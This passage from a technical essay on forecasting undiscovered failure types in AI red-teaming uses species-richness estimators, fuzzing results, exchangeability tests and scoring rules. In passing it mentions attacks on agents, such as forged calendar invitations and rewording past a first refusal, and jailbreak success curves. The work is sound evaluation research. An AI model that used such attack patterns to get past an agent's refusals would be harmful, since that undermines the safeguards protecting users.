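In red teaming, the rule that defines failure types sometimes limits how many there can be. If each pairing of a model with a scenario counts as one type, there can't be more types than pairings, but a rule based on underlying weaknesses sets no such limit.

This problem has little effect on short-range forecasts. The 1,000 extra types in the example above would add only 0.1 to the expected number of discoveries in the next 1,000 attempts, because types too rare to show up in one campaign will mostly stay hidden in a second of the same size. A developer can therefore defend a forecast of about 11 new types in the next 1,000 attempts, with a range of 4 to 18, and can add that at least about 16 types probably remain. The developer would need an argument from outside the log to claim that "we have found 30 of about 50 failure types".

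### The total probability of unseen types

The discovery probability is easier to estimate than the number of unseen types because extremely rare types contribute little to it. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most about $0.62/n$ for large $n$. For 1,000 attempts, this means a typical error of no more than 2.5 percentage points, far less than the 15 or 16 points that the looser guarantees allowed. Their formula for the error in a particular case is approximately

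$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n}+\frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right],$$

which for the running example gives a typical error of 0.5 points around the estimate of 1.4%.

An error of half a point is small in absolute terms but more than a third of the estimate. Proportional error matters if someone will multiply the estimate by a large number of attempts. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can make the proportional error shrink to zero for every distribution as the sample grows.

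The proof uses types whose probabilities fall off quickly and come in pairs. In each pair, one type has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, but nobody knows which is which. Suppose the sample contains every type from the more common pairs, one type from the next pair, and nothing else. If the missing type in that pair is the larger one, the unseen probability is 1.4 times what it would be if it were the smaller one. The sample can be the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them. There is a small but positive probability of such a sample however long the sampling continues.

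This limits what can be guaranteed, but estimates can still usually be good. Mossel and Ohannessian also note that Good–Turing's proportional error shrinks to zero as the sample grows if the probabilities have a heavy tail, roughly a power law. A system with a long tail of rare failures keeps producing singletons, which provide evidence about the unseen types. If the probabilities fall off quickly, the sample may contain only one or two singletons.

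### Rare severe harms

A campaign may find no instance at all of a particular severe harm. Good–Turing then estimates the chance of finding one as zero, and a Bayesian forecast over a long horizon depends mostly on the prior, as Ana's and Ben's did. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Kaur calls the upper limit an evidential ceiling: under a fixed testing budget, no single result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk by more than this factor. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of acceptable risk is a clean sheet. If the harm rate is $p_1$ under elevated risk and $p_0$ under acceptable risk, $n$ clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of

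$$\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}\right)^n .$$

Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and takes the acceptable rate to be half the elevated one.

| Elevated harm rate | Shift in the odds from 520 clean prompts | Chance of 520 clean prompts at the elevated rate | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.30 | 59% | 4,602 |
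| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 95% | 46,049 |

Someone who initially gave both hypotheses equal probability would reduce the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 7% in the first row, but only to 44% in the second. If the alternative to 1 in 1,000 were zero instead of half that rate, 520 clean prompts would still shift the odds by a factor of only 1.7. A sample of $n$ prompts with no failures is informative mainly about failure rates of $1/n$ or higher, and a long-horizon forecast depends on rates well below that.

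Kaur uses the first row to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the 520 prompts should produce about five harmful responses, so seeing only one would favour the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7. At 1 in 1,000, seeing one harmful response favours the elevated rate by a factor of 1.5, which is slightly stronger evidence than seeing none.

These calculations assume that the prompts are nearly independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. If each template has ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a standard correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274. The shift in the first row then drops from 13.7 to about 4. Kaur describes this substitution as a rough approximation, but any positive correlation makes a run with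 no failures more likely and therefore weaker evidence.

### Whether discovery slows down logarithmically

Evidence from other systems could help a forecaster choose between the Dirichlet process and a power law. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) postulate in *The Architecture of Errors* that, for a fixed use of a language model, with the same kinds of tasks, tools and standards, the number of distinct failure modes found after $T$ failures is at most $A+\sigma\ln T$, up to some maximum. Here $\sigma$ is the slope of the curve, not the Pitman–Yor discount. The Dirichlet process also gives logarithmic growth, with slope $\theta$.

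The slope is based on three published classifications of model errors. The highest value, $17/\ln 10{,}000 \approx 1.85$, comes from one that sorted about 10,000 failures into 17 categories. If the bound is close to the true curve, finding five more modes at this slope would take about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more about 220 times as many.

But a single endpoint can't establish the shape of a curve. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 also passes through 17 categories at 10,000 failures, but at a million failures it reaches 170, while the logarithmic curve reaches only 26. Arbuzov and colleagues name a power law with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6 as the rival hypothesis. The slope also depends on how finely the researchers who drew up each classification chose to divide the errors, as well as on the models' behaviour. The running example divides them much more finely,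 and its slope is 14.2.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, nobody had published the decisive measurement, a plot of distinct modes against sample size, for any classification of language-model errors. The closest published curve from red teaming appears to be in *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents with a sequence of attack strategies. Its "discovery" curve gives the probability that at least one jailbreak has succeeded by each point in the sequence. It stops at the first success for each task, so it does not count how many different failure types the testers would find.

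Any team that has sorted its logged failures into types can plot the missing curve of types against failures by averaging over random subsets of the log. In the running example, 25 failures contain 14 types on average, 50 contain 21, and all 100 contain 30. The first doubling adds 7.1 types and the second adds 9.0. The fitted Dirichlet process predicts gains of 7.1 and 8.2, and the heavier-tailed Pitman–Yor setting predicts 6.9 and 9.3. With only 100 failures, the observed curve is within one type of both predictions, even though the two models differ by about 150 types over the next 10,000 failures.

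## How adaptive testing breaks exchangeability

All the forecasts so far assume that later attempts will be of the same kind as earlier ones, but red-teamers rarely work that way. A tester who breaks the email agent with a forged calendar invitation will probably try another invitation next, and one whose invitations fail will move on to attachments. This is adaptive testing, in which earlier results influence the choice of later attempts.

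Adaptation does no harm if all attacks are equally likely to reveal any given failure type, because the choice of attack then doesn't matter. Usually the chances differ between attacks, so the probabilities $p_i$ that the forecast treats as fixed change as testers switch attacks during the campaign.

### Two strategies, one after the other

Suppose testers use an attack strategy, A, that can reveal ten failure types, each with a probability of 0.01 per attempt. After 1,000 attempts, each type has appeared about ten times. The probability that a particular type has appeared exactly once is

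$$1000\times 0.01\times 0.99^{999}\approx 0.0004.$$

The log therefore has a 99.6% chance of containing no singletons, in which case the Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability is zero. This is an excellent forecast for strategy A, which has almost certainly revealed all ten of its types.

The testers now switch to strategy B, which can reveal 20 other types, again with a probability of 0.01 each. Their first attempt has a 20% chance of a discovery. They should find about 13 new types in 100 attempts and practically all 20 in 1,000. The forecast of zero was right for A, which could not reveal these types, but it was not based on any information about B. Böhme compares this kind of gap to a worldwide rainforest survey that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

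A Bayesian forecast does little better. For a log of 100 failures spanning ten types, the fitted Dirichlet process has $\theta\approx 2.6$. It predicts 1.8 new types in the next 100 failures, with at least a 95% chance of four or fewer, but under strategy B those failures would reveal nearly all 20.

The combined sequence is not exchangeable, because moving a failure of one of B's types from attempt 1,005 to attempt 5 turns a possible log into an impossible one.

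Attempts can be exchangeable even when testers use two strategies. If the testers had tossed a coin before each attempt to choose between A and B, the attempts would have been exchangeable, and all 30 types would have had a probability of 0.005 throughout. After 1,000 attempts, the log would contain about one singleton on average. The estimated discovery probability would be about 0.1%, which is also the average true value. Böhme makes the same point about a fuzzer that generates mostly programs with loops, because loops have revealed many bugs in the past. The fuzzer's results support valid forecasts for that fuzzer as long as it keeps the same preference throughout the campaign.

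Old data can also distort the forecast after a switch. After 100 attempts with B, the testers would have about 7.4 singletons. Dividing that number by all 1,100 attempts gives a discovery probability of 0.7%, while the true figure is 7.3%. Dividing by B's 100 attempts alone gives 7.4%.

### What testers' habits do to the counts

The tester in the toy case changes strategy once, but real testers adapt in several ways, and these don't all bias the forecast in the same direction. The table shows two common habits in the running example. The undiscovered types and their probabilities are the same in every row.

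| Log | Attempts | Singletons | Types seen twice | Estimated discovery probability | Chao estimate of unfound types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1,000 | 14 | 6 | 1.4% | 16 |
| Testers repeat each singleton once, successfully | 1,014 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| A filter blocks each type once it has appeared | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 3.0% | 435 |

**Repeating what worked** makes the forecast too low. Fourteen follow-up attempts are enough to turn every singleton into a type seen twice, which makes the campaign look complete. The Dirichlet forecast is less sensitive because it uses only the numbers of failures and types. Its probability that the next failure is of a new type falls from 12.4% to 10.2%. A low forecast is partly justified if the testers plan to keep repeating old attacks, since those will rarely find a new type, but it is wrong for a new team starting from scratch.

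**Rewarding novelty, or blocking known failures,** has the opposite effect. A bug bounty that pays only for the first report of each flaw gives testers no reason to record a repeat, and a filter may make repeats impossible. Nearly every type is then a singleton. The usual Chao formula divides by the number of types seen twice, so if there are none, Böhme substitutes $f_1(f_1-1)/2$, which gives the 435 in the table. For the same reason, Böhme excludes fuzzers based on symbolic execution from the species framework. These fuzzers analyse a program so that each new input takes a path no earlier input took. A path's probability therefore drops to zero as soon as the fuzzer finds it, and the number of singletons reflects the search method instead of how much remains undiscovered.

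**Learning** makes the forecast too low because it opens up failure types that earlier attempts could hardly reach. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web server that checks a request's method, then its path, then its login token, and has a bug that only an administrator's request can trigger. Suppose there are three such checks and a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each. Guessing all three at once takes a billion attempts on average, but someone who can tell when a check has been passed, and keeps the part that worked, needs about 3,000. Similarly, a red-teamer who learns which wording gets past an agent's first refusal needs far fewer attempts to find the failures behind it.

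Patches can bias the forecast in either direction. Strictly speaking, a patch starts a new campaign. If the testers keep a single log, a failure type they saw only once before the repair permanently remains a singleton, which makes the forecast too high. But the patch may also introduce new failures or expose old ones, which would make a forecast based on the old log too low. For example, an agent that used to leak a file in its first step may now reach its second step and delete something.

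**Stopping after a success**, as in the tests in *Helpful to a Fault*, changes which attempts enter the log. If half the tasks produce a failure on 50% of attempts and the other half on 1%, testers who stop at the first one make an average of two attempts on each easy task and 100 on each hard one. About 2% of the attempts in their log (2 in 102) produce a failure, compared with 25.5% if they had spread their attempts evenly over the tasks. Each task also contributes at most one failure, so any observed type that can occur in only one task is a singleton, which raises the estimated discovery probability.

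Ending a whole campaign early can bias estimates too. If the true failure rate is 10% and testers stop at their first failure, the observed fraction of failures averages 26% over many such campaigns. A Bayesian forecast doesn't need a correction for this, provided the attempts are exchangeable and the decision to stop depends only on the recorded results. Nine passes followed by a failure have probability $\theta(1-\theta)^9$, where $\theta$ is the failure rate, whether or not the testers planned to stop there.

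More often, testers stop because discoveries have become rare. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider a rule that would end a campaign once it finds fewer than, say, ten new branches of code per 15 minutes. Such rules tend to end campaigns during lulls, when the log makes the system look better explored than it is. Once the fuzzer AFL has made enough passes through its stored inputs, a built-in rule stops it after a full pass without a discovery. According to Böhme, this rule would have ended the tests of OpenSSL, an encryption library, within six hours. Over the next 42 hours, the fuzzer found about 300 paths beyond the 1,041 it already had.

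The effect of sharing findings depends on what testers share. A working prompt can lead to repeats, a list of known failures to avoid can lead to singletons, and a new technique can open up new types of failure. Organisers may not know that testers are sharing findings.

### Measurements from fuzzing

Researchers have measured the effect of adaptation most directly in fuzzing, where they can keep a campaign running and compare its discoveries with the forecast. A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs the same way throughout, so its attempts are close to exchangeable. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches. It stores any input that reaches new code as a "seed" and makes later inputs by altering the stored seeds. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that every new seed changes the distribution of later inputs, which raises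 the probability of finding a given bug.

Böhme ran a version of AFL, a greybox fuzzer, on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours. In the table, the implied total is the average number of paths found after six hours divided by the estimated share of paths found by then.

| Program | Found after 6 hours | Total implied at 6 hours | Found after 48 hours | Found after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
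| json | 2,612 | 2,646 | 2,657 | 2,665 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,336 | 2,547 | 2,623 |
| OpenSSL | 1,041 | 1,206 | 1,356 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 6,672 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,554 | 2,568 |
| Wireshark | 427 | 436 | 454 | 456 |

Within 48 hours, the fuzzer had found more paths than the implied total in four of the six programs. It also exceeded the implied total for libxml2 when Böhme extended the runs to 800 hours, finding 10,846 paths on average. The exception is ffmpeg, whose implied total was about 30% higher than the number of paths found in 100 hours. Adaptation only partly explains the low totals, because the Chao estimate behind them is a lower bound even for exchangeable attempts.

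The effect of adaptation is clearer when discoveries come in surges. In the week-long campaign described earlier, on the image library libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours, but then rose steeply to close to 5,000 by the twelfth hour. In one of the ten shorter runs on the same library, the count stayed near 2,000 for about 65 hours before jumping to 2,500. Böhme attributes such jumps to inputs that happen to contain a "magic number", a particular value the program requires before it does anything interesting.

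Forecasts of the fuzzer's code coverage also missed a surge. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but actual coverage reached 83.3%.

From 18 hours onwards, Böhme's forecasts of the number of paths up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the true number for all six programs. This error is a percentage of all the paths found so far, not just the new ones, so it can be small even when the forecast of new paths is poor. In json, the fuzzer found only eight new paths between 48 and 100 hours, so even a forecast of no new paths would have been within 0.3% of the true total.

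In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied the discovery probability and found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in a greybox campaign. When the estimate reaches an acceptable level, the fuzzer might have to run for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. This is the same error as in the toy case, where a long record of earlier, less effective attempts dilutes the evidence from recent ones.

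They proposed two kinds of correction. A reset estimator counts singletons only in the data since a recent seed was added. A mean local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, estimates the chance of a discovery when the fuzzer alters that seed, and averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. The equivalent for a red team would be a separate record for each basic attack its testers build on.

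### Errors in opposite directions

Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both corrections and examined another problem that makes estimates too high. One input to a program exercises many pieces of code, and pieces on the same route tend to appear together, so an input that takes a rare route through 1,000 pieces creates 1,000 singletons at once. In their illustration, this raises the Good–Turing figure from 0.04 to about 10, which can't be a probability. They therefore count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, as in the earlier example of 14 singletons from seven attempts.

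With blackbox fuzzing, this change reduced the median error across eight programs to about a fifth of Good–Turing's. In one run on the font library FreeType, the log had 425 singletons after 24 hours, which came from only 59 inputs. A further set of inputs, as large as the set generated in those 24 hours, included 58 that reached new code. The dependence here is between pieces of code within one input, so it is separate from dependence between attempts.

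In a red-team log, counting related failures separately pushes the estimate up, while dilution from earlier attempts pushes it down. These two problems can partly cancel each other, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

With greybox fuzzing, none of the estimators did well on all eight programs. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the observed discovery probability, calculated from the log-scale errors that Lee and Böhme report.

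| Estimator | Typical error over eight programs | Range across programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low | 100 to 200,000 times too low |
| Mean local | about 70 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
| Mean local, counting inputs with singletons | about 33 times too high | 2 to 680 times too high |

Part of the reset estimator's error may come from its formula, which, as Lee and Böhme write it, counts singletons only in the recent data but divides by all inputs since the start of the campaign, so old inputs still lower the estimate. The mean local estimators have a different weakness. They give each seed that the fuzzer has not yet used a default discovery probability of one half, and a campaign that keeps adding seeds always has many unused seeds.

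When deciding whether to release a system, an estimate that is 33 times too high is safer than one that is too low, but it is of little use for planning the next round of tests. The conditions were also favourable for a correction, because the researchers knew exactly when each new seed arrived and which seed each input came from. Few red-team logs record a tester's reasoning in that much detail.

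### Whether the bias fades

The main reply is that adaptive bias shrinks as discoveries slow down. A greybox fuzzer changes its behaviour only when it finds something new. Once discoveries are rare, it cycles through the same seeds for hours or days, and Böhme argues that in the limit it becomes a blackbox fuzzer. Each new seed also has less effect on later attempts than the last. If the fuzzer picks seeds equally often, the eleventh seed receives 9% of later attempts and the thousandth only 0.1%. Liyanage reports a proof, under assumptions described as realistic, that the bias declines as the number of inputs grows.

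Attanayake and colleagues have designed a practical test of the proposal that adaptive bias is negligible once the number of types seen twice reaches the number seen once. Their registered report sets out the methods before the researchers collect the results. They plan to run the fuzzer AFL++ with and without its feedback and check whether the two estimates of the total agree at that point. They will also use ten artificial programs whose reachable code is known exactly. Each program will get 30 runs lasting a week, or up to two weeks if necessary, and the researchers will compare twelve estimators. Slides from March 2026 still presented only the design. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the bias might shrink, level off or grow again during a campaign.

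Another 2026 paper from the same group, *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues), gives some reason for doubt. It describes existing estimators that assume no particular distribution as sometimes inaccurate and unstable, with estimates that are often too high. As its title indicates, choosing a better-fitting distribution did not solve the problem.

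Equal numbers of singletons and types seen twice would be a poor signal for red-teamers, because they can produce it by accident. The running example has 14 singletons and six types seen twice. If the testers reproduce four of the singletons, there are ten of each, but the testers have learned nothing about the types still undiscovered.

The claim that bias fades is most convincing for an automated attacker that has a fixed set of methods and runs for a very long time. Even then, a slowdown may be temporary, as it was when one libjpeg-turbo run seemed nearly finished for 65 hours. After only one minute of fuzzing, Böhme's estimates of the total ranged from 90% too low for ffmpeg to about seven times the final figure for json. A minute of fuzzing is a large sample by red-teaming standards, since AFL generated about 88,000 inputs per minute over the first 12 hours of the week-long libjpeg-turbo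 campaign. A red-team campaign of 1,000 attempts could easily end before the bias has begun to fade.

The argument also depends on the tester carrying on as before when it finds nothing new. A fuzzer does this, but human testers and capable AI agents look for another approach. In the toy case, discoveries had stopped under strategy A, which is when testers would be most likely to try strategy B.

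Another approach is to extrapolate the trend in discoveries without assuming that the attempts are exchangeable. Liyanage found that the discovery probability in greybox campaigns fell roughly along a straight line against the number of inputs on a log-log plot. For most programs, a line fitted to the first 10,000 inputs explained more than 97% of the variation over a billion inputs. But a good fit on a logarithmic scale can still leave errors of several times the true value. Extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues, and it may not if the testing strategy changes.

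Ecologists can correct for some kinds of adaptive search. In adaptive cluster sampling, a surveyor who finds a rare plant then searches the neighbouring plots. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by weighting each find by one over its probability of entering the sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends developing similar corrections for fuzzing. Such a correction is difficult for a red team because nobody knows the probability that a tester would have followed a particular hunch.

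The same paper points out that software testers, unlike ecologists, can measure the bias during the campaign by comparing predictions with results. In the toy case, a forecast of no new types would have had a 99% chance of failing within the first 20 attempts with strategy B. The testers would have discovered the error quickly, but only after switching strategies.

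## Checking the log and scoring the forecast

Testers can check a log for adaptation before any forecast fails. If the attempts are exchangeable, their recorded order should look random.

### Splitting the failures in half

List the 100 failures of the running example in the order they occurred, and count the types that first appear among the last 50. All of such a type's failures lie in the second half. Under exchangeability, this happens to a type seen $r$ times with probability

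$$\binom{50}{r}\Big/\binom{100}{r},$$

which is close to one in $2^r$ for small $r$. It is exactly 1/2 for a singleton, 0.247 for a type seen twice and 0.121 for one seen three times. The 14 singletons therefore contribute 7.0 to the expected count, the six types seen twice contribute 1.5, and all the others together contribute 0.5. About 9 of the 30 types should make their first appearance in the second half.

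The standard deviation is 1.9. It would be 2.25 if the types were independent, but exactly 50 failures must fall in each half, so each type that lands in the second half makes the others less likely to land there. Splitting the full log at attempt 500 also gives an expected count of 9, but the standard deviation is 2.2 because the number of failures in each half can vary. This split is also sensitive to changes in the failure rate.

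Suppose the log shows 15 late first appearances. An exact test needs no prior and no assumption about how common the types are:

1. Choose the statistic before looking at the order. Here it is the number of types that first appear in the second half.
2. Shuffle the 100 type labels at random and count again. Do this 9,999 times.
3. Add the real order to the shuffled ones, which makes 10,000 orders, and find the share with a count of 15 or more. This share is the p-value. To test for unusually low counts as well, double the smaller of the two tail shares.

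For the running example, about 0.2% of orders have 15 or more late first appearances, so the order almost certainly matters. The test doesn't identify the cause. The testers could have learned a new technique halfway through, or they could have followed each success with variations on it. If each type's failures came in one unbroken run, with the runs in random order, the expected number of late first appearances would also be about 15.

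The person who sorts the failures into types can also create an order effect, for example by becoming less willing to merge similar failures as the work goes on. Going through the transcripts in random order avoids this.

### Comparing two discovery curves

The half-split test looks at only one point in the campaign. A rarefaction curve extends the comparison to every point. It gives the expected number of types in a random subsample of $n$ failures, and Collins and Simberloff (2009), in *Rarefaction and nonrandom spatial dispersion patterns*, state the formula:

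$$E[S_n]=S-\sum_{i=1}^{S}\binom{N-N_i}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of failures, $S$ is the number of types, and $N_i$ is the number of failures of type $i$. Each term in the sum is the probability that the subsample contains no failures of type $i$. Gotelli and Colwell (2001) explain in *Quantifying biodiversity* that this curve is the average of the real discovery curve over all reorderings of the data.

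The table compares it with two invented orders of the running example's failures.

| Failures so far | Rarefaction curve | Types found, typical order | Types found, late order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.9 | 14 | 11 |
| 50 | 21.0 | 21 | 15 |
| 75 | 26.1 | 26 | 24 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

All three columns end at 30, so they can differ only at earlier points. At the midpoint, the late order is six types below the rarefaction curve, the same discrepancy as in the half-split test. To use the whole curve, testers can take the largest gap at any point as their statistic and compare it with the largest gap in each shuffled order. Choosing the point with the largest gap by eye and testing only that point would produce too many false alarms.

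Ecologists have the same problem with organisms that grow in clumps. Collins and Simberloff compared rarefaction with curves built up from neighbouring individuals in ten field surveys. In eight of them, rarefaction overestimated the number of species in a smaller area, by 14% on average and up to 34%. In simulations, the clumping of the three most common species did not predict the size of the error, which depended substantially on the rarer ones. A red team that records the time and tester only for its common failures would therefore lose much of the evidence.

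Gotelli and Colwell also describe a version that resamples whole samples instead of individuals. For a red team, this means shuffling whole sessions while keeping the order within each one. If shuffling single failures rarely produces 15 late types but shuffling sessions often does, clumping within sessions may explain the result. If shuffling sessions also rarely produces 15, something probably changed between sessions.

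### Testing while the campaign runs

A permutation test is designed for a finished log. If testers repeat it after every attempt and stop at the first small p-value, they will raise far too many false alarms. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes such a martingale as the capital of a gambler who bets against exchangeability in a fair game. One of its examples is a stream of attacks on a computer system, where a new kind of attack should raise an alarm.

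The method first scores how unusual each observation is among those so far. For failure types, the score could be 1 if the type has appeared exactly once and 0 otherwise. Suppose the newest failure is the 50th, and 10 of the 50 have a score of 1. If every ordering of the failures is equally likely, the newest has a 20% chance of being one of those 10, which would make it a discovery.

The method turns this into a p-value by ranking the newest failure among all 50 and breaking ties at random. Discoveries get p-values between 0 and 0.2, and repeats between 0.2 and 1. Under exchangeability, the p-values from successive failures are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

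The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each p-value $p$ arrives, the gambler chooses a betting function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and then multiplies the capital by the function's value at $p$. For example, the function $1.5-p$ multiplies the capital by between 1.3 and 1.5 on a discovery and by between 0.5 and 1.3 on a repeat. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the capital ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$, by Ville's inequality. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives the example of an alarm set to go off at a capital of 100, which has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, however often someone checks.

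This protection makes the test slow. If the real chance of a discovery were 40% instead of 20%, and this gap persisted, the capital would typically grow by about 5% per failure and take about 90 failures to reach 100. Vovk shows that the best bet follows the true distribution of the p-values. In this example, that bet would multiply the capital by 2 on a discovery and by 0.75 on a repeat, but would still need about 44 failures to reach 100.

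Testers rarely know the true distribution. The Simple Jumper, a standard method, divides the capital among five bets and keeps moving a small part of it between them to adapt when a different bet starts to win. Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the method may miss changes that leave the average p-value the same, and adds curved betting functions to detect them. The addition could matter for testers who alternate between bursts of discovery and long runs of repeats.

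In Vovk's examples, the capital rose to about $5\times10^{18}$ on 9,298 handwritten digits but fell to 0.014 on a shuffled copy. On 740 records of absences from work, the capital only just passed 100, and evidence against exchangeability appeared only after about 650 records. A gambler loses capital while the data are exchangeable, so a change late in a long campaign may take a long time to detect.

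A variant called CUSUM raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a chosen factor since any earlier point. It responds faster to late changes but has a weaker guarantee. With a factor of 100, the average wait for the first false alarm is at least 100 observations, so a campaign of 1,000 attempts could produce several false alarms.

Other tests suit a plain record of passes and failures. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves that a gambler can't make money if he sees the full sequence and must never have an advantage under any exchangeable distribution. This is why Vovk's gambler sees only the p-values. The paper develops a different kind of test for patterns in which one result affects the next, as when testers follow up a success. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) describes a test in which the gambler bets on observations two at a time.

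### Scoring one block at a time

A test of order can discredit a forecast's assumptions, but it doesn't measure how good the forecast is. To measure that, testers can divide the log into blocks in its real order, forecast each block from the earlier ones only, and compare the forecast with the result. For each block, they should record whether the predictive interval contained the result and the probability the forecast gave that result.

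Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, is proper, and lower scores are better. If the next failure has a 14% chance of being of a new type, the expected score is 0.405 for a forecast of 14%, 0.464 for 5% and 0.475 for 30%. The proof uses the same inequality that Vovk uses to find the best bet.

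One forecast for the late order in the table above uses a Dirichlet process, refitted after each block of 25 failures. A second forecast predicts the number of new types in each block with a Poisson distribution whose mean is the average number of new types per block so far.

| Block | New types found | Dirichlet forecast (95% range) | Probability it gave the result | Steady forecast | Probability it gave the result |
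|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 4 | 4.1 (1 to 8) | 21% | 11 | 1.0% |
| Third | 9 | 2.5 (0 to 6) | 0.04% | 7.5 | 11% |
| Fourth | 6 | 3.0 (0 to 6) | 4.7% | 8 | 12% |

The Dirichlet forecast has a total score of 12.4, of which 7.8 comes from the third block. The steady forecast scores 8.9, so it gave the three results together about 35 times as much probability. In the typical order, with 7, 5 and 4 new types in the later blocks, the Dirichlet forecast is better, scoring 5.1 against the steady forecast's 10.8. The final counts are the same in both orders, so a forecaster who saw only those counts could not have known which method had predicted better.

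The interval record is easier to explain to a developer but contains less information. The Dirichlet range contained two of the three results in the late order and all three in the typical one. Three results are too few to measure calibration, because intervals that contain 95% of results in the long run would contain all three 86% of the time, and intervals that contain only 70% would still do so 34% of the time. Testers need to combine blocks from many campaigns to measure it.

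### What scored forecasts exist

Nobody appears to have scored a forecast of new failure types against later blocks of a published red-team campaign. Li and colleagues tested KnowSum's forecasts in a similar way, but only on shuffled responses, and shuffling hides any effect of order. The curve of failure modes that Arbuzov and colleagues call for would also hide it if the subsamples were random.

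The closest evidence comes from fuzzing. Böhme's forecasts of the number of program paths had average errors ranging from about 20% too low to 50% too high in the first 12 hours, but were within 2% after 18 hours. After the early overestimates, the forecasts were generally slightly too low, which Böhme attributes partly to the fuzzer's adaptation. The evaluation measured the average error and its spread, but not how often an interval contained the result.

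*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that one method that allows for adaptation reduced the average error by 35% to 77% in predicting when a fuzzer would reach a target coverage rate. Estimates of the total are much harder to score because, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) notes, nobody can work out from a real program's code alone how much of it is reachable.

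### What a clean result leaves open

A short log can pass these tests even when order matters. In the running example, about 3% of random orders have 13 or more late first appearances, so 13 is a reasonable alarm threshold. If a change in the testers' methods raised the expected count from 9 to 11 without changing the spread, the count would reach 13 only about one time in five.

Some logs can't fail the half-split test. If a filter blocks each failure type after its first appearance, all 30 recorded failures are singletons, and 15 of them fall in the second half in every order. The p-value is then always 1, even though the testing is clearly adaptive. Testers would have to look at the passes as well, since failures should become rarer as the filter blocks more types.

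Opposite effects can also cancel out. Learning a new technique increases the number of late first appearances, while spending more of the second half on old attacks reduces it. A team that does both could get a count of 9. Splitting the log by tester or by technique might separate the two effects, but each part would contain fewer failures, so its test would have even less power.

The tests can only check whether the attempts already in the log resemble one another, however long the log is. In the earlier example of two strategies, the 1,000 attempts with strategy A would have passed these tests at the usual rate, and a forecast of no new types would have scored very well on every late block until the testers switched to strategy B. A forecaster who knows that a new team with different tools will take over next week should not treat that team's attempts as exchangeable with the old ones,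 whatever the test results.

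## Designing a campaign whose results can be forecast

Testers can plan part of a campaign in advance to meet the forecaster's assumptions, rather than relying on tests of the finished log. They can also record their choices in enough detail for the forecaster to account for them in a model. Each of these arrangements means finding fewer failures, forecasting less precisely or making extra assumptions.

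### A sample that never reacts

In the simplest design, testers spend most of the budget searching however they like and reserve the rest for a fixed generator, a written procedure that produces attempts at random, regardless of how earlier attempts turned out. It might pick one of 50 attack techniques and one of 200 tasks at random, then have an attack model with frozen settings write the message. The forecaster uses only the generator's attempts.

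A fixed generator can include an attacker that adapts within an attempt. An attack agent can change tactics over 20 messages as long as it starts each attempt with a clean memory, because each complete attempt is then an independent draw. The generator is no longer fixed if the agent carries notes from one attempt to the next, or if someone removes prompts that have already worked.

Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, calculate budgets for this kind of testing in models of network protocols and similar systems. Their tester repeatedly draws operating conditions from a declared distribution and checks a list of requirements. If a random test exposes violation $j$ with probability $q_j$, the expected number of violations still undiscovered after $k$ tests is

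$$\sum_j (1-q_j)^k,$$

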